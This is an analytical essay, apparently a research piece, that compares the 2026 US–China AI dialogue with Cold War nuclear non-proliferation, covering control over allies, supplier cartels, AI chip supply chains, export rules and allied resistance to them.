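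Trump and Xi agreed to resume talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. The first session took place in September, during a round of trade talks in New York, and was led by Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent, according to CCTV News. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry announced the session alongside items on tariffs and investment. For now, trade officials are handling AI, whereas arms control diplomats negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

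At their summit in Washington later that month, the presidents made the dialogue permanent and added the incident channel. The two governments announced this in nearly identical words, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. Both gave the purpose as "to exchange views on risks and benefits". The White House called the technology "SI", for super intelligence, and promised another exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese State Council called it AI and wrote "in November 2026". Neither passage mentions other countries' AI.

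The governments didn't explain which incidents would justify using the channel, but experts who spoke to VOA suggested some thresholds. Triolo suggested using it when an autonomous agent gains unauthorized access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson thought anything affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. All of these incidents involve harm that one of the two countries might suffer or cause.

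Xi called for safeguards at the September summit, while Trump resisted new curbs. By November, Bessent was presenting the talks as a way to manage shared risks. According to The Straits Times, he told the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York on November 10 that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", but that the two countries' interests would not always coincide. He expected the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen to advance the dialogue.

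Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on November 19, but accounts of the trip by KJZZ and VOA and in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describe no separate session at which officials compared testing methods or incident reports. Whether the promised November exchange took place therefore depends on whether the leaders' discussion counts as one. The meeting's most definite result was an oral understanding that humans must take part in military decisions involving AI. Neither government has said how that would work or who would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The two governments would still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough.

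Trump's guardrails are even vaguer. He announced them on November 20, during a long press briefing, without saying what they would cover or when the two sides would negotiate them. VOA reports that he had just declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The two positions are compatible if he prefers rules made by two governments to rules made by an international body. A joint policy on third states would fit that preference, but one remark is weak evidence that he holds it.

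McGuire argued after the September summit that its limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could allow, because each side thinks it can win the AI race and is therefore wary of anything that might slow it down. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University also had modest hopes, telling VOA that the realistic goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks.

The November outcome mostly supports McGuire's view, since nothing the presidents agreed to binds either country to do anything specific. But it is too early to conclude that the two countries can go no further. In six months, their governments went from agreeing to talk to announcing that they would write rules, and the presidents expected to meet again in December. Washington and Moscow installed their own hotline in 1963, five years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature. However,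 both were already worried about a third state, West Germany, and no such shared worry lies behind the US–Chinese AI channel.

### The competition to supply other countries

Both governments are trying to spread their AI abroad, which makes a shared fear of third states less likely. In July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai, according to Asia Times (2026). East View Press' *AI for good* lists earlier projects, including a translation system for earthquake relief in Myanmar, mining software in Thailand and a disaster-warning system that China's weather service donated to Djibouti and Mongolia. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) points out that the first session of the new dialogue took place while Beijing was courting other countries with open-source AI.

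Washington has similar ambitions. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote American AI abroad in complete packages, from chips and data center equipment to models and applications. But his policy is inconsistent. KJZZ reports that at the November briefing he also said he would not allow American companies to build data centers abroad. Enforcing that would limit other countries' access to compute without any help from China. He said it while urging American communities to accept data centers, so he was probably thinking more about investment at home than about any danger abroad.

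In Coe and Vaynman's account, a client with its own bomb needed its patron less. AI exports often have the opposite effect. A country that rents American cloud computing or builds its public services on a Chinese company's software needs its supplier for repairs, updates and replacements, so each sale tends to increase the supplier's influence. Model weights are an exception, because a government that has a copy can run it without anyone's permission. Unless AI makes clients more independent, the United States and China may not have the experience that turned the superpowers against proliferation.

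In the invented example used earlier for nuclear enforcement, joint limits with five hold-outs stop being worthwhile once each power could gain 20 or more by supplying its own friends. For AI, a large market or a contest for influence in Africa and Southeast Asia would raise that gain. A serious accident or attack would strengthen the case for joint limits by making other states' restraint more valuable.

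Exporting AI conflicts only partly with limiting its spread. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the superpowers keep selling reactors while they opposed the spread of bombs, and the United States and China could likewise keep dangerous models scarce without banning flood warning systems. General-purpose models are harder to deal with because they can help both hospitals and bomb-makers. Restricting them would also hurt China politically. Its officials and scholars tell developing countries that AI "should not become a game of the rich countries", and a pact with Washington to keep the best models from those countries would look like such a game.

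## Control over allies, then and now

For two rival great powers to limit a technology together, each needs bloc discipline, which is the ability to make its allies follow its policy on that technology. In the nuclear case, this ability came from four things an ally could lose: the great power's promise of defense, its troops on the ally's territory, trade and credit, and supplies for the ally's nuclear program.

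A promise of defense gives a patron the most leverage, but threatening to withdraw it also gives the ally a better reason to want its own bomb. Troops make the promise believable, and removing them has the same drawback. A patron can cut trade and credit gradually without making the ally feel unsafe. Withholding nuclear supplies hinders the ally's nuclear program directly, but only if nobody else will sell them. The ally must also believe the threat. In Miller's theory, which Saunders and colleagues discuss, an ally believes it only if a law commits Washington to impose sanctions or Washington has actually imposed them.

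### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea secretly began work on a nuclear bomb after losing some of its American protection. In 1970 the Nixon administration told President Park Chung-hee that it would withdraw about 20,000 of the 63,000 American soldiers in his country. By 1974 Park's officials were negotiating to buy a reprocessing plant from France and reactors from Canada. *The United States and South Korea’s Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017) collects the declassified American records of what followed. The South Korean government called the plant a small research facility. When an American official told South Korea's ambassador that it could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium in a year of uninterrupted operation, enough for about three bombs, the ambassador conceded that the point was "devastating".

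South Korea's government still refused to cancel the reprocessing plant, and complained that Washington let Japan do the same thing. In November 1975, senior State Department officials Habib and Lord advised Kissinger in *Korean Reprocessing* (1975) to threaten Seoul with the loss of $249 million in American credits for a power reactor. The threat was credible because congressional committees had already warned that they were unlikely to approve the credits if the plant went ahead. Habib and Lord also wanted to refuse permission to reprocess American fuel and to warn that future nuclear cooperation was at risk. They did not propose threatening the alliance, but they wanted to tell Seoul that cancellation was important to the whole relationship.

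Cleary (2012), in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*, a study of four such American attempts, writes that US officials also threatened to withdraw troops. If so, they went further than Habib and Lord recommended. Park may not have needed to be told, since he had already seen one division leave. In August 1975, US defense secretary James Schlesinger had used the American guarantee as an argument rather than a threat. He told Park that the United States could deter Soviet nuclear threats but South Korea could not, and that a Korean bomb would give Moscow an excuse to threaten the country with nuclear weapons.

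Habib and Lord recognized that American pressure would be weaker if South Korea could buy its nuclear equipment from other countries. Canada had pushed Seoul to ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty in April 1975 as a condition of a reactor sale. It later threatened to withhold the reactors unless Seoul gave up the French plant, according to Gheorghe. A French official told the Americans that Paris would not object to a cancellation if the manufacturer, Saint-Gobain, recovered its costs.

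South Korea ended its negotiations with France in January 1976 and suspended its weapons program that December, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*. Kissinger agreed with Canada's foreign minister that they had delivered a "knockout blow", a remark quoted in History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*. They were a little too confident, because South Korean scientists later experimented with enriching uranium and the government kept trying to preserve a weapons option until around 1981.

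The Soviet Union took no visible part in pressing Seoul, but its restraint toward North Korea still mattered. *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, a 1975 memorandum by Lodal and Elliott of Kissinger's staff, warned that North Korea would press its allies for whatever the South obtained. Moscow did not help North Korea build a bomb, and it joined the suppliers' talks in London.

Taiwan depended on Washington even more. It had lost its seat at the United Nations in 1971 and had no other patron. Its nuclear research also endangered the Nixon and Carter administrations' efforts to build relations with Beijing. *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) describes how American officials warned Taiwan in 1973 that it risked losing nuclear cooperation, then confronted its government in 1976, 1977 and 1978. In September 1976 Taiwan promised to stop all work on reprocessing. After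 inspectors found suspicious activity a few months later, the State Department demanded that Taiwan redirect its nuclear research toward producing power, and Premier Chiang Ching-kuo gave in. Taiwan closed a heavy water reactor project and a laboratory for handling highly radioactive material, according to a White House memorandum quoted by the Taipei Times (2007).

In 1978 American inspectors saw signs of secret work on enrichment, and Chiang had to promise again. He complained that Washington treated Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate". The CIA recruited agents inside the nuclear research institute, and in early 1988 American officials found that Taiwan had built a new hot cell, a shielded chamber where technicians can extract plutonium from used fuel. Washington made Taiwan dismantle the hot cell and shut down its main research reactor.

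The Soviet Union had no role in Taiwan's case. In both successes the United States and its allies did the work, and Moscow only had to stay out.

### Eastern Europe and Romania

Moscow controlled its allies largely through the terms on which it supplied them. In December 1967 it offered Romania a power reactor on condition that Romania import Soviet fuel and return it after use, which would have left Romania no used fuel from which to extract plutonium. Moscow probably had little need for explicit threats over nuclear matters, because it had troops in several Eastern European countries and the region's governments relied on it to stay in power. None of these allies built a bomb, but there is little sign that any except Romania seriously tried, so the Soviet terms may be only part of the reason.

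Romania's prime minister told Soviet leaders in 1967 that his country would probably build nuclear weapons if it could. According to Gheorghe, Romania avoided Soviet conditions by bargaining with the West. It had already played Britain off against France to get a research reactor in 1966. It then discussed power reactors with Canada, Italy, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. Canada's offer was so generous that the head of the Canadian supplier asked, "Are we that desperate?!" Romania eventually agreed to buy five Canadian reactors, of a type that produces more plutonium than the one Moscow had offered. In 1978 it bought hot cells from a French company that charged less than its American competitor and accepted looser inspections. Romanian scientists used them to extract plutonium in 1985.

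The United States made it harder for the Soviet Union to control its allies. An American company sold Romania a research reactor in 1974, and two years later the US government discussed selling it hot cells. The superpowers had by then been opposing proliferation together for about a decade, but American governments had been cultivating Romania because it was the most independent member of the Soviet bloc. The United States therefore competed to supply Romania, whereas the Soviet Union had stayed out of South Korea.

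### Allies that went ahead

France tested its first bomb in 1960. It had its own scientists, uranium and nuclear industry, so the United States had little to withhold. The United States also could not easily stop protecting France while defending West Germany next door. American troops in France gave it no leverage either, since President de Gaulle ordered them out in 1966.

The Soviet Union had more help to withhold from China. It helped China build its first uranium plants, but in 1959 it refused to deliver a promised sample bomb, and the following year it recalled its advisers. The United States approached Moscow in 1963 about stopping the Chinese bomb, but China finished the work alone and tested one in 1964. Cutting off help probably delayed the bomb, but it also left Moscow with no more help to threaten to withdraw. Cleary recounts that Kissinger later saw a similar problem with Pakistan,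 which was receiving so few American weapons that a threat to stop selling them meant little.

Israel built its bomb with a French-supplied reactor. President Kennedy pressed for inspections but got only limited visits, and by 1969 President Nixon had in effect accepted an Israeli arsenal that neither government would acknowledge. *US alliance dynamics and nuclear proliferation in the Cold War*, a review of a book on alliances, points out in a note that Israel, South Africa and Pakistan all built weapons while informally allied with the United States. An informal ally has a weaker security guarantee to lose. Israel's success also made other allies harder to discipline. According to Cleary, Park and his advisers hoped that Washington would eventually accept a South Korean bomb as it had accepted Israel's.

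The United States also struggled to control its allies' nuclear exports. In 1975 West Germany agreed to supply Brazil with up to eight reactors and with enrichment and reprocessing technology. President Ford and Kissinger met the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, three times that year without bringing up the sale. President Carter sent his vice president to Bonn to object, but West Germany accepted only stricter inspections and went ahead. Cleary suggests that the two countries needed each other too much for American threats to be believable. West Germany stopped licensing further exports of reprocessing plants in June 1977, too late to affect the contract with Brazil.

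Judging by this record, a patron could discipline an ally that was exposed to attack, had few other suppliers, and needed the patron more than the patron needed it. South Korea and Taiwan met all three conditions, and both were dictatorships at the time. Burr notes that Taiwan's leaders could give in to Washington without regard to public opinion. An elected government would find such concessions harder to make.

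### What the United States and China could withhold

Most countries that might train advanced AI models of their own are American allies or partners. They include Britain, France, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Israel and the Gulf states. India is the main exception. The two AI powers have very different means of influencing third states:

| What a third state could lose | From the United States | From China |
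|---|---|---|
| Promise of defense | Treaties with most of Europe, Japan, South Korea, Australia and others | One defense treaty, with North Korea |
| Troops | Large bases in Europe, East Asia and the Gulf | Very few forces abroad |
| Trade and credit | Access to a huge market and to the dollar | Access to a huge market, and loans for ports, railways and power plants |
| The technology itself | The best AI chips, most large cloud services and many leading models | Telecom networks, cheaper cloud services and open-weight models |

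Trade gives China considerable influence, but less than an alliance would. In 2016 South Korea agreed to host an American missile defense system that Beijing opposed. China cut group tourism to South Korea and closed most of the stores in China owned by Lotte, the company that had provided the site. With American troops on its soil, South Korea could withstand these losses, and it kept the system. China did win a smaller concession, as Seoul said it had no plans to accept more such systems.

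China would therefore have few states to bring into a joint arrangement on AI. Washington would have to do most of the persuading and would attract most of the resentment. The nuclear cases suggest that the arrangement could still work, since Moscow did not secure the compliance of either South Korea or Taiwan. Beijing could make a similar contribution by refusing to supply chips, engineers or capable models to a country that Washington was pressing. It would have a motive to do so, because the countries held back would include Japan and South Korea. But Washington would be restraining its own allies and getting little from China in return beyond a refusal to supply them, which would be hard to defend to Congress or to an ally.

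The United States has so far used its influence over allies' AI mostly for other purposes. It came closest to limiting allies' access to AI in January 2025, when the Biden administration issued a rule on exports of advanced chips. The rule gave 18 allies and partners nearly unrestricted access and set limits for most other countries, including Poland, Portugal and several other NATO members. The European Commission objected that the rule split EU members into two groups. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, days before companies had to comply, so it is unknown whether allies would have accepted it.

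American pressure has achieved more in the Gulf. G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates, used Chinese equipment and owned shares in Chinese technology companies. Under US pressure, it sold the shares and began replacing the equipment. In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42. In May 2025, President Trump and the Emirati president announced plans for a large data center campus in Abu Dhabi. That November, the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements.

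Like the terms Moscow offered Romania, these let the supplier keep some control over what it has sold, but their main purpose is to keep the chips away from China. The published conditions do not prevent either country from training its own models, and an Emirati university released a new one with G42 in September 2025. The Emirates gave up a Chinese supplier in exchange for a great deal of computing power, whereas South Korea gave up a plutonium plant in 1976. If Trump acted on his November 2026 remark about data centers abroad, he would take back part of what he promised the Gulf states.

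Using such influence can weaken it, as events in Europe show. In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, who then lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court. The episode still alarmed European officials, who saw that an American president might be able to interrupt services their own governments relied on. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German product.

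The European Commission was already planning to reduce this dependence. In February 2025 it announced a €20 billion fund for several very large AI computing centers, each with about 100,000 advanced chips. For the foreseeable future, most of those chips would have to come from American companies. Europe would rely less on American cloud services but would still need American technology, so an export ban could stop the plan. A ban would also hurt the United States, since Europe is a major market and allied countries make many of the chips and the tools for producing them. The United States would be in much the same position as with West Germany in 1975.

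Washington has not yet asked an ally to stop training large models, so its control over allies' AI development is untested where it matters most for collusion with China. It is still far from making such a request. In October 2025, for example, Nvidia announced that it would supply more than 260,000 AI chips to South Korea's government and leading companies, partly so that they could build their own models.

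### Companies with customers abroad

In the nuclear cases, American officials could deal with governments because a government ran every weapons program. *The rise of the autocratic nuclear marketplace*, a study of American and Russian reactor exports, shows that suppliers were more varied, from fully state-run enterprises to private firms with little official support. Private companies sometimes caused trouble. Gheorghe cites an earlier study's finding that an American firm helped design India's reprocessing plant, apparently without needing a license. But a reactor sale usually required export permits, official loans and an agreement between two governments. Once Washington had persuaded Seoul and Paris, neither Saint-Gobain nor South Korea's scientists could continue with the South Korean plant alone.

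Unlike nuclear weapons programs, AI developers are mostly companies with private investors and customers in many countries, so a superpower now has to influence both an ally's government and the companies there. If Washington wanted to stop Mistral from training a more capable model, it would first have to persuade the French government, which would then need the legal power and political will to stop the company. A threat to France's security would worry French ministers far more than Mistral's investors, and Mistral could meanwhile rent chips in another country or publish its model weights before a ban took effect.

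A company is more exposed than a government to the loss of chips, cloud services, investment and customers, and American companies control much of the supply of all four. Washington can therefore influence a foreign developer without help from the developer's government. Microsoft's investment in G42 worked partly this way. The two companies signed a security agreement backed by both governments, and Microsoft's president joined G42's board. Washington had no comparable representative inside South Korea's weapons program during the Cold War.

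The same companies can also resist. Nvidia publicly attacked the Biden administration's chip rule, and Microsoft asked for looser limits on countries such as Poland and the United Arab Emirates, where it had customers and data centers. Nuclear exporters lobbied too, but they sold a few reactors at a time to a small number of buyers. The largest AI companies get a substantial part of their business from foreign sales, so they would organize against a policy of restraining allies in Washington before any opposition formed in Paris or Seoul.

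Beijing may have less trouble with its own companies. *The rise of the autocratic nuclear marketplace* finds that Moscow could sustain reactor exports more easily than Washington because its industry was better protected from domestic opposition. The study concerns promoting exports, not restraining them, and firms such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are not state enterprises like Russia's reactor builder. Still, a government that can push its companies to sell abroad can probably also order them to stop. In a joint AI policy, that power could matter more than a few extra treaty allies, because Washington would most need Chinese companies not to supply the countries that American companies had cut off.

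## Who controls the scarce input: fissile material and AI chips

A great power can persuade its companies and allies to stop supplying a country and still fail if someone else will sell. The United States and the Soviet Union had this problem too, because they never held a lasting monopoly on nuclear supply, though short histories of the Cold War often suggest they did.

During the Second World War, the United States and Britain began buying up uranium ore, partly to keep it from the Soviet Union. But uranium turned out to be common, and prospectors soon found large deposits on several continents. The American lead in enrichment lasted longer. Outside the communist countries, most power reactors that needed enriched fuel still got it from the United States into the 1970s. But Britain, France and Canada built reactors that run on natural uranium, and a country with such a reactor could skip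 enrichment and extract plutonium from the used fuel.

### Suppliers the superpowers did not control

Gheorghe lists five countries besides the superpowers that could build their own reactors, enrichment plants and reprocessing plants early in the Cold War: Britain, Canada, France, Norway and Sweden. These countries had few qualms about selling their knowledge and assumed that the superpowers would deal with any resulting proliferation.

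The superpowers tried to control this market by entering it, though this added two more sellers. President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace program, announced in December 1953, offered civilian nuclear help to countries that gave up the bomb, and Moscow soon started a similar program. Gheorghe interprets both programs as attempts to influence what buyers received and how they used it.

India took advantage of the competition among suppliers. Homi Bhabha, who ran its atomic energy commission, negotiated with several governments at once and made sure each knew about the others. France signed a cooperation agreement in 1951 and proposed a research reactor. British officials worried that they were "running a bad third to the French and the Americans", and in 1955 they gave India a design for a better one. That July, while the United States was arranging to set up another reactor near Bombay, Bhabha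 accepted an invitation to Moscow. Indian officials later told the Americans about the attractive terms the Soviet Union could offer.

Canada and the United States supplied CIRUS, the reactor that made the plutonium for India's 1974 nuclear test. The United States contributed ten tons of heavy water, which slows neutrons enough for natural uranium to sustain a chain reaction. American analysts admitted that India might have bought the heavy water elsewhere if the need had been less urgent. India first produced plutonium in 1964, in a reprocessing plant that used American technology. It refused to put its imported plants under international inspection and accepted only looser arrangements with each supplier.

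Gheorghe illustrates a buyer's advantage with a standard formula. A buyer who has $n$ possible suppliers and plays $r$ of them against one another can do so in

$$\frac{n!}{r!\,(n-r)!}$$

ways. With ten suppliers and four bidders at a time, that makes 210 combinations. With only one supplier the buyer has no one to play off, but she finds that this has hardly ever happened in the nuclear market.

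India had capable scientists and a strong motive after China's 1964 test, so it might have built a bomb without imports, but imports made the work faster. No supplier sold India a weapon, and each could justify its sales by reasoning that a rival would have made them instead.

### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

The superpowers' first attempt to coordinate exporters was the Zangger Committee, an informal group that began listing the technologies most likely to help a weapons program in the early 1970s. The market kept growing, and by the middle of the decade China, Italy, Pakistan, South Africa and West Germany had also begun selling nuclear technology. The Cold War blocs regularly traded nuclear goods with each other, and the Soviet Union was negotiating to sell highly enriched uranium to West Germany, the country it most feared would build a bomb.

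The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which began meeting in 1975 after India's nuclear test, went further. In January 1976 its members adopted guidelines against selling enrichment and reprocessing plants to countries that lacked them. The guidelines are not a treaty, so each government applies them through its own export licenses. France and West Germany joined the group only after both Washington and Moscow pressed them.

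Exporters shared a fear of proliferation, but they also had a commercial reason to cooperate, which Vaynman and Volpe emphasize in their chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. The exporters wanted fair competition, and a company can accept strict conditions more easily if its rivals face them too.

The group restored partial control. According to Gheorghe, no country that began seeking the bomb in the later Cold War obtained it. South Africa and Pakistan built weapons in those years but had started earlier. Pakistan's program also shows how a buyer could get around the guidelines. The engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, where he had worked, and Pakistan then bought parts from European companies instead of ordering a complete plant.

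After the 1991 Gulf War exposed a secret Iraqi nuclear program that had used foreign technology, the members required customers to accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities. They also added a control list for dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and eventually China joined the group. Pakistan did not join, and its centrifuge technology reached North Korea and Iran. In 2008 the group gave an exemption to India, whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation.

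Some specialists doubt that supply controls can do much more. In 2014 the nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp argued that a country with modest industry can build simple centrifuges on its own, which no agreement among exporters would prevent. The superpowers and other suppliers could make fissile material harder to get, but even together they never fully controlled it.

### How an AI chip reaches a data center

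An AI chip begins as a design. Engineers, most often at the American company Nvidia, decide how to arrange tens of billions of tiny electrical switches called transistors. They depend on design software that checks the layout for errors and turns it into instructions for a factory. Three companies, all based mainly in the United States, sell most of this software.

The factory must then print the pattern on a disk of silicon called a wafer. A lithography machine does this by shining light through or off a patterned plate onto a wafer coated with photoresist, a chemical that changes where light strikes it. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, which the machine produces by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes these machines (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). Each costs well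 over $100 million.

Older machines use deep ultraviolet light, and the best of them print through a thin film of water to sharpen the image, a technique called immersion. A chipmaker without the newest machines can expose the same layer of a chip several times to get finer patterns. This is slower and ruins more chips, but the Chinese manufacturer SMIC has used it to make fairly advanced processors for Huawei.

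Lithography is one of many steps in making a chip. Other machines coat the wafer, etch away material, deposit new layers and look for defects, in a cycle that takes about three months. American and Japanese companies make most of this equipment, and Japanese companies also dominate the supply of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in lithography. TSMC, a Taiwanese contract chipmaker, makes nearly all leading AI processors.

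Each AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips placed right beside the processor, so that the processor doesn't have to wait for data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make most of this memory, and the American company Micron makes the rest. TSMC usually joins the memory and processor into one package, and other companies then build the packages into servers.

The market shares below are rough industry estimates for 2025:

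| Product or step | Leading firms | Share | Where they are based |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip design | Nvidia | About 80% or more | United States |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | About 75% together | United States (Siemens EDA has a German owner) |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML | 100% | Netherlands |
| Photoresist coating machines | Tokyo Electron | About 90% | Japan |
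| Advanced photoresist | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu and others | About 90% together | Japan |
| Fabrication of the most advanced processors | TSMC | About 90% | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung | About 80% together | South Korea |

### Whether AI has chokepoints

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Belfield argues that chips should be easier to control than fissile material. He cites a count of 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use good on the nuclear suppliers' list, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe take the opposite view, that AI "lacks the choke points" of technologies that depend on rare materials or specialized factories. They cite DeepSeek's success despite American chip controls.

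Belfield is right that chokepoints exist. It is hard to think of a more specialized factory than TSMC's, and ASML is a sole seller, which Gheorghe hardly ever found in the nuclear market. DeepSeek is weak evidence against chokepoints. It trained the model behind its breakthrough on about 2,000 Nvidia H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to stay just within the first American limits and could legally sell to China until late 2023. DeepSeek therefore depended on the same supply chain as its American competitors. Its success shows that the first limits were too loose to stop a skilled developer.

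But Belfield's count exaggerates the difference between the two supply chains. The nuclear dual-use list mostly covers materials and components, such as high-strength aluminum, machine tools and pressure gauges. ASML also buys components from thousands of suppliers. It would be fairer to compare ASML with the few companies that can deliver a complete enrichment plant.

The long list of component makers still matters because a determined buyer may be able to assemble the parts itself, as Pakistan did with centrifuges. Nobody outside ASML has yet assembled a commercial extreme ultraviolet machine. By the end of 2025 Chinese engineers had a prototype that could generate the light, but it had not produced working chips. Because the final assembly is so difficult, advanced chips are probably easier to control than enrichment, though harder than a count of one to three suggests.

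Vaynman and Volpe are more convincing about how much a chokepoint can achieve. Unlike a bomb program without fissile material, an AI developer with too few chips can train a smaller model, take longer or start from published weights. Chip controls make AI development slower and more expensive but don't prevent it. Belfield accepts part of this, saying that his proposals would be much less attractive if progress no longer depended on ever more compute, or if developers could spread training across many sites.

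Two other features make chips easier to control. The most advanced AI chips make up less than one percent of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips, so governments could restrict them without disturbing most of the electronics trade. They also go out of date within a few years, so a country that wants to stay near the frontier has to keep buying them. Plutonium, by contrast, remains usable in weapons for decades.

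These advantages may not last. Ansari (2026) warns in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the period when concentrated manufacturing makes control practical is getting shorter. China is building its own supply chain, and the United States, Japan and Europe are subsidizing new factories. TSMC expects to put about 30 percent of its most advanced capacity in Arizona, which would give Washington more direct control but make Taiwan less indispensable.

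### Few firms in other countries

Concentration would be enough for joint control if the United States and China governed the companies. The leading chip designers, most design software and several major toolmakers are American. Most of the other firms in the table are based in the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, and none are in China. During the Cold War, both superpowers could make everything a bomb needed at home, but so could several other countries. Neither the United States nor China can now make a leading AI chip entirely at home.

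This matters less than it seems for limiting most third countries. Hardly any country outside the existing chipmaking centers buys ASML's best machines. A country that wants to train a large model usually buys or rents finished Nvidia chips, and the US government can require a license for those chips even when TSMC makes them. The US would need Taiwan's help mainly to limit a country that designed its own chips and ordered them from TSMC.

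China could also weaken an American refusal to sell chips by selling its own. In 2025 US officials estimated that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, most of them for customers in China. The rest could have supplied few countries. If Chinese output grows, Huawei could become a real alternative to Nvidia, and a buyer could bargain with the two sides as India once did. Beijing's agreement not to sell would then matter much more to Washington than it does now.

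### American rules for foreign-made goods

The United States influences the foreign part of the supply chain through the foreign direct product rule. Export controls normally cover goods that leave a country's territory, but this rule also covers certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment.

Suppose a Chinese company designs an AI chip and orders it from TSMC. The chip never enters the United States, but TSMC makes it with American design software and etching machines. If the chip or the customer falls under the rule, TSMC needs an American license to deliver it. If TSMC delivered the chip without one, Washington could fine the company or cut off the equipment, spare parts and software its factories depend on.

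Washington used the rule against Huawei in 2020, and TSMC stopped taking the company's orders. In October 2022, Washington applied versions of the rule to advanced AI chips and supercomputers. In December 2024, it extended the approach to more chipmaking tools and to high-bandwidth memory. The new restrictions on tools exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had strict controls of their own, but not South Korea or Taiwan. The exemption gave allies a reason to adopt their own controls rather than be subject to Washington's.

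The United States had a weaker version of this power over nuclear supply. A country that bought American reactor fuel often needed American permission to reprocess it, so Washington kept some control over fuel it had already sold. It had no comparable control over a French reprocessing plant, so it had to persuade France. With the foreign direct product rule, the United States can coerce suppliers in a way it could not in the 1970s, as long as they can't replace American tools.

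### What the allies accepted and resisted

The Netherlands has accepted most of the restrictions Washington asked for, though it has objected to the way Washington sought them. In 2019, after American lobbying, the Dutch government declined to renew ASML's license to ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China. In 2023 it began requiring licenses for the more advanced immersion machines. Washington then used its own rules to block some older models, and in 2024 the Dutch government put those models under Dutch licenses, which kept the restrictions in place but meant ASML would apply to The Hague instead of Washington.

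The MATCH Act, a bill that would require the US government to negotiate matching controls with allies, has turned these objections into open opposition. Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*, reports that the Senate version allows 150 days for the talks, with a possible extension of up to 90. If the talks fail and further delay would harm national security, the Commerce Department would have to restrict certain foreign equipment itself. The bill also covers repairs, software updates and other services at designated Chinese factories. Without these services, machines that China already owns would gradually become less productive.

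The Dutch government called the bill's effect on ASML's sales unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). On November 25, 2026, Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said his government was trying to stop the bill from passing. The bill's sponsors still expected to attach it to the annual defense bill. Zhang reports that ASML made 29.1 percent of its sales in China in 2025 and expected about 20 percent in 2026. ASML's chief financial officer has argued that the restrictions would speed up the development of Chinese competitors.

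Berendsen was speaking in Beijing. In 1975 both superpowers pushed France and West Germany toward the same cartel, but Washington and Beijing now want opposite things from the Netherlands. Dutch resistance is therefore poor evidence of how the Netherlands would respond if both powers supported limits on third states. China would no longer object, and ASML would lose very little, because few of its customers are in the affected countries.

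Japan began requiring export licenses for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, without naming China as the target. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay critical of American policy, says that the first US controls drew Japan and the Netherlands unwillingly into the dispute. Both countries continued to resist American requests about how customers use the equipment and what their own citizens may do for Chinese chipmakers. Belfield is more optimistic, writing that the producer countries think participation serves their interests because they share American concerns about China and value the alliance. The two accounts are largely compatible, since a government can want the restrictions and still resent their terms.

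South Korea relied on American exemptions instead of adopting similar public controls. Samsung and SK Hynix, the country's largest companies, make a large share of their ordinary memory chips in China and need foreign equipment to keep those factories running. After the October 2022 rules, Washington gave both companies permission to bring in American tools, at first for a year and then indefinitely. At the end of 2025, it replaced the indefinite permission with annual licenses.

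Taiwan has gone furthest in adopting the restrictions as its own policy. In June 2025 it put Huawei and SMIC on a list of companies to which Taiwanese firms may not export strategic goods without a license. It also has a reason to keep the most advanced production at home, because many Taiwanese believe that the world's dependence on their chips makes an attack less likely. Moving that production to Arizona would strengthen American control over AI chips but weaken what Taiwan regards as part of its protection.

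### How much smuggling leaks

Smugglers usually buy AI servers through a front company in a country such as Malaysia or Singapore, declare a false final customer and ship the servers on to China. Ansari points out that export controls depend on governments being able to check who uses a chip after its sale, detect its diversion through another country and stop a restricted customer from renting similar computing power. The controls do not give governments these abilities.

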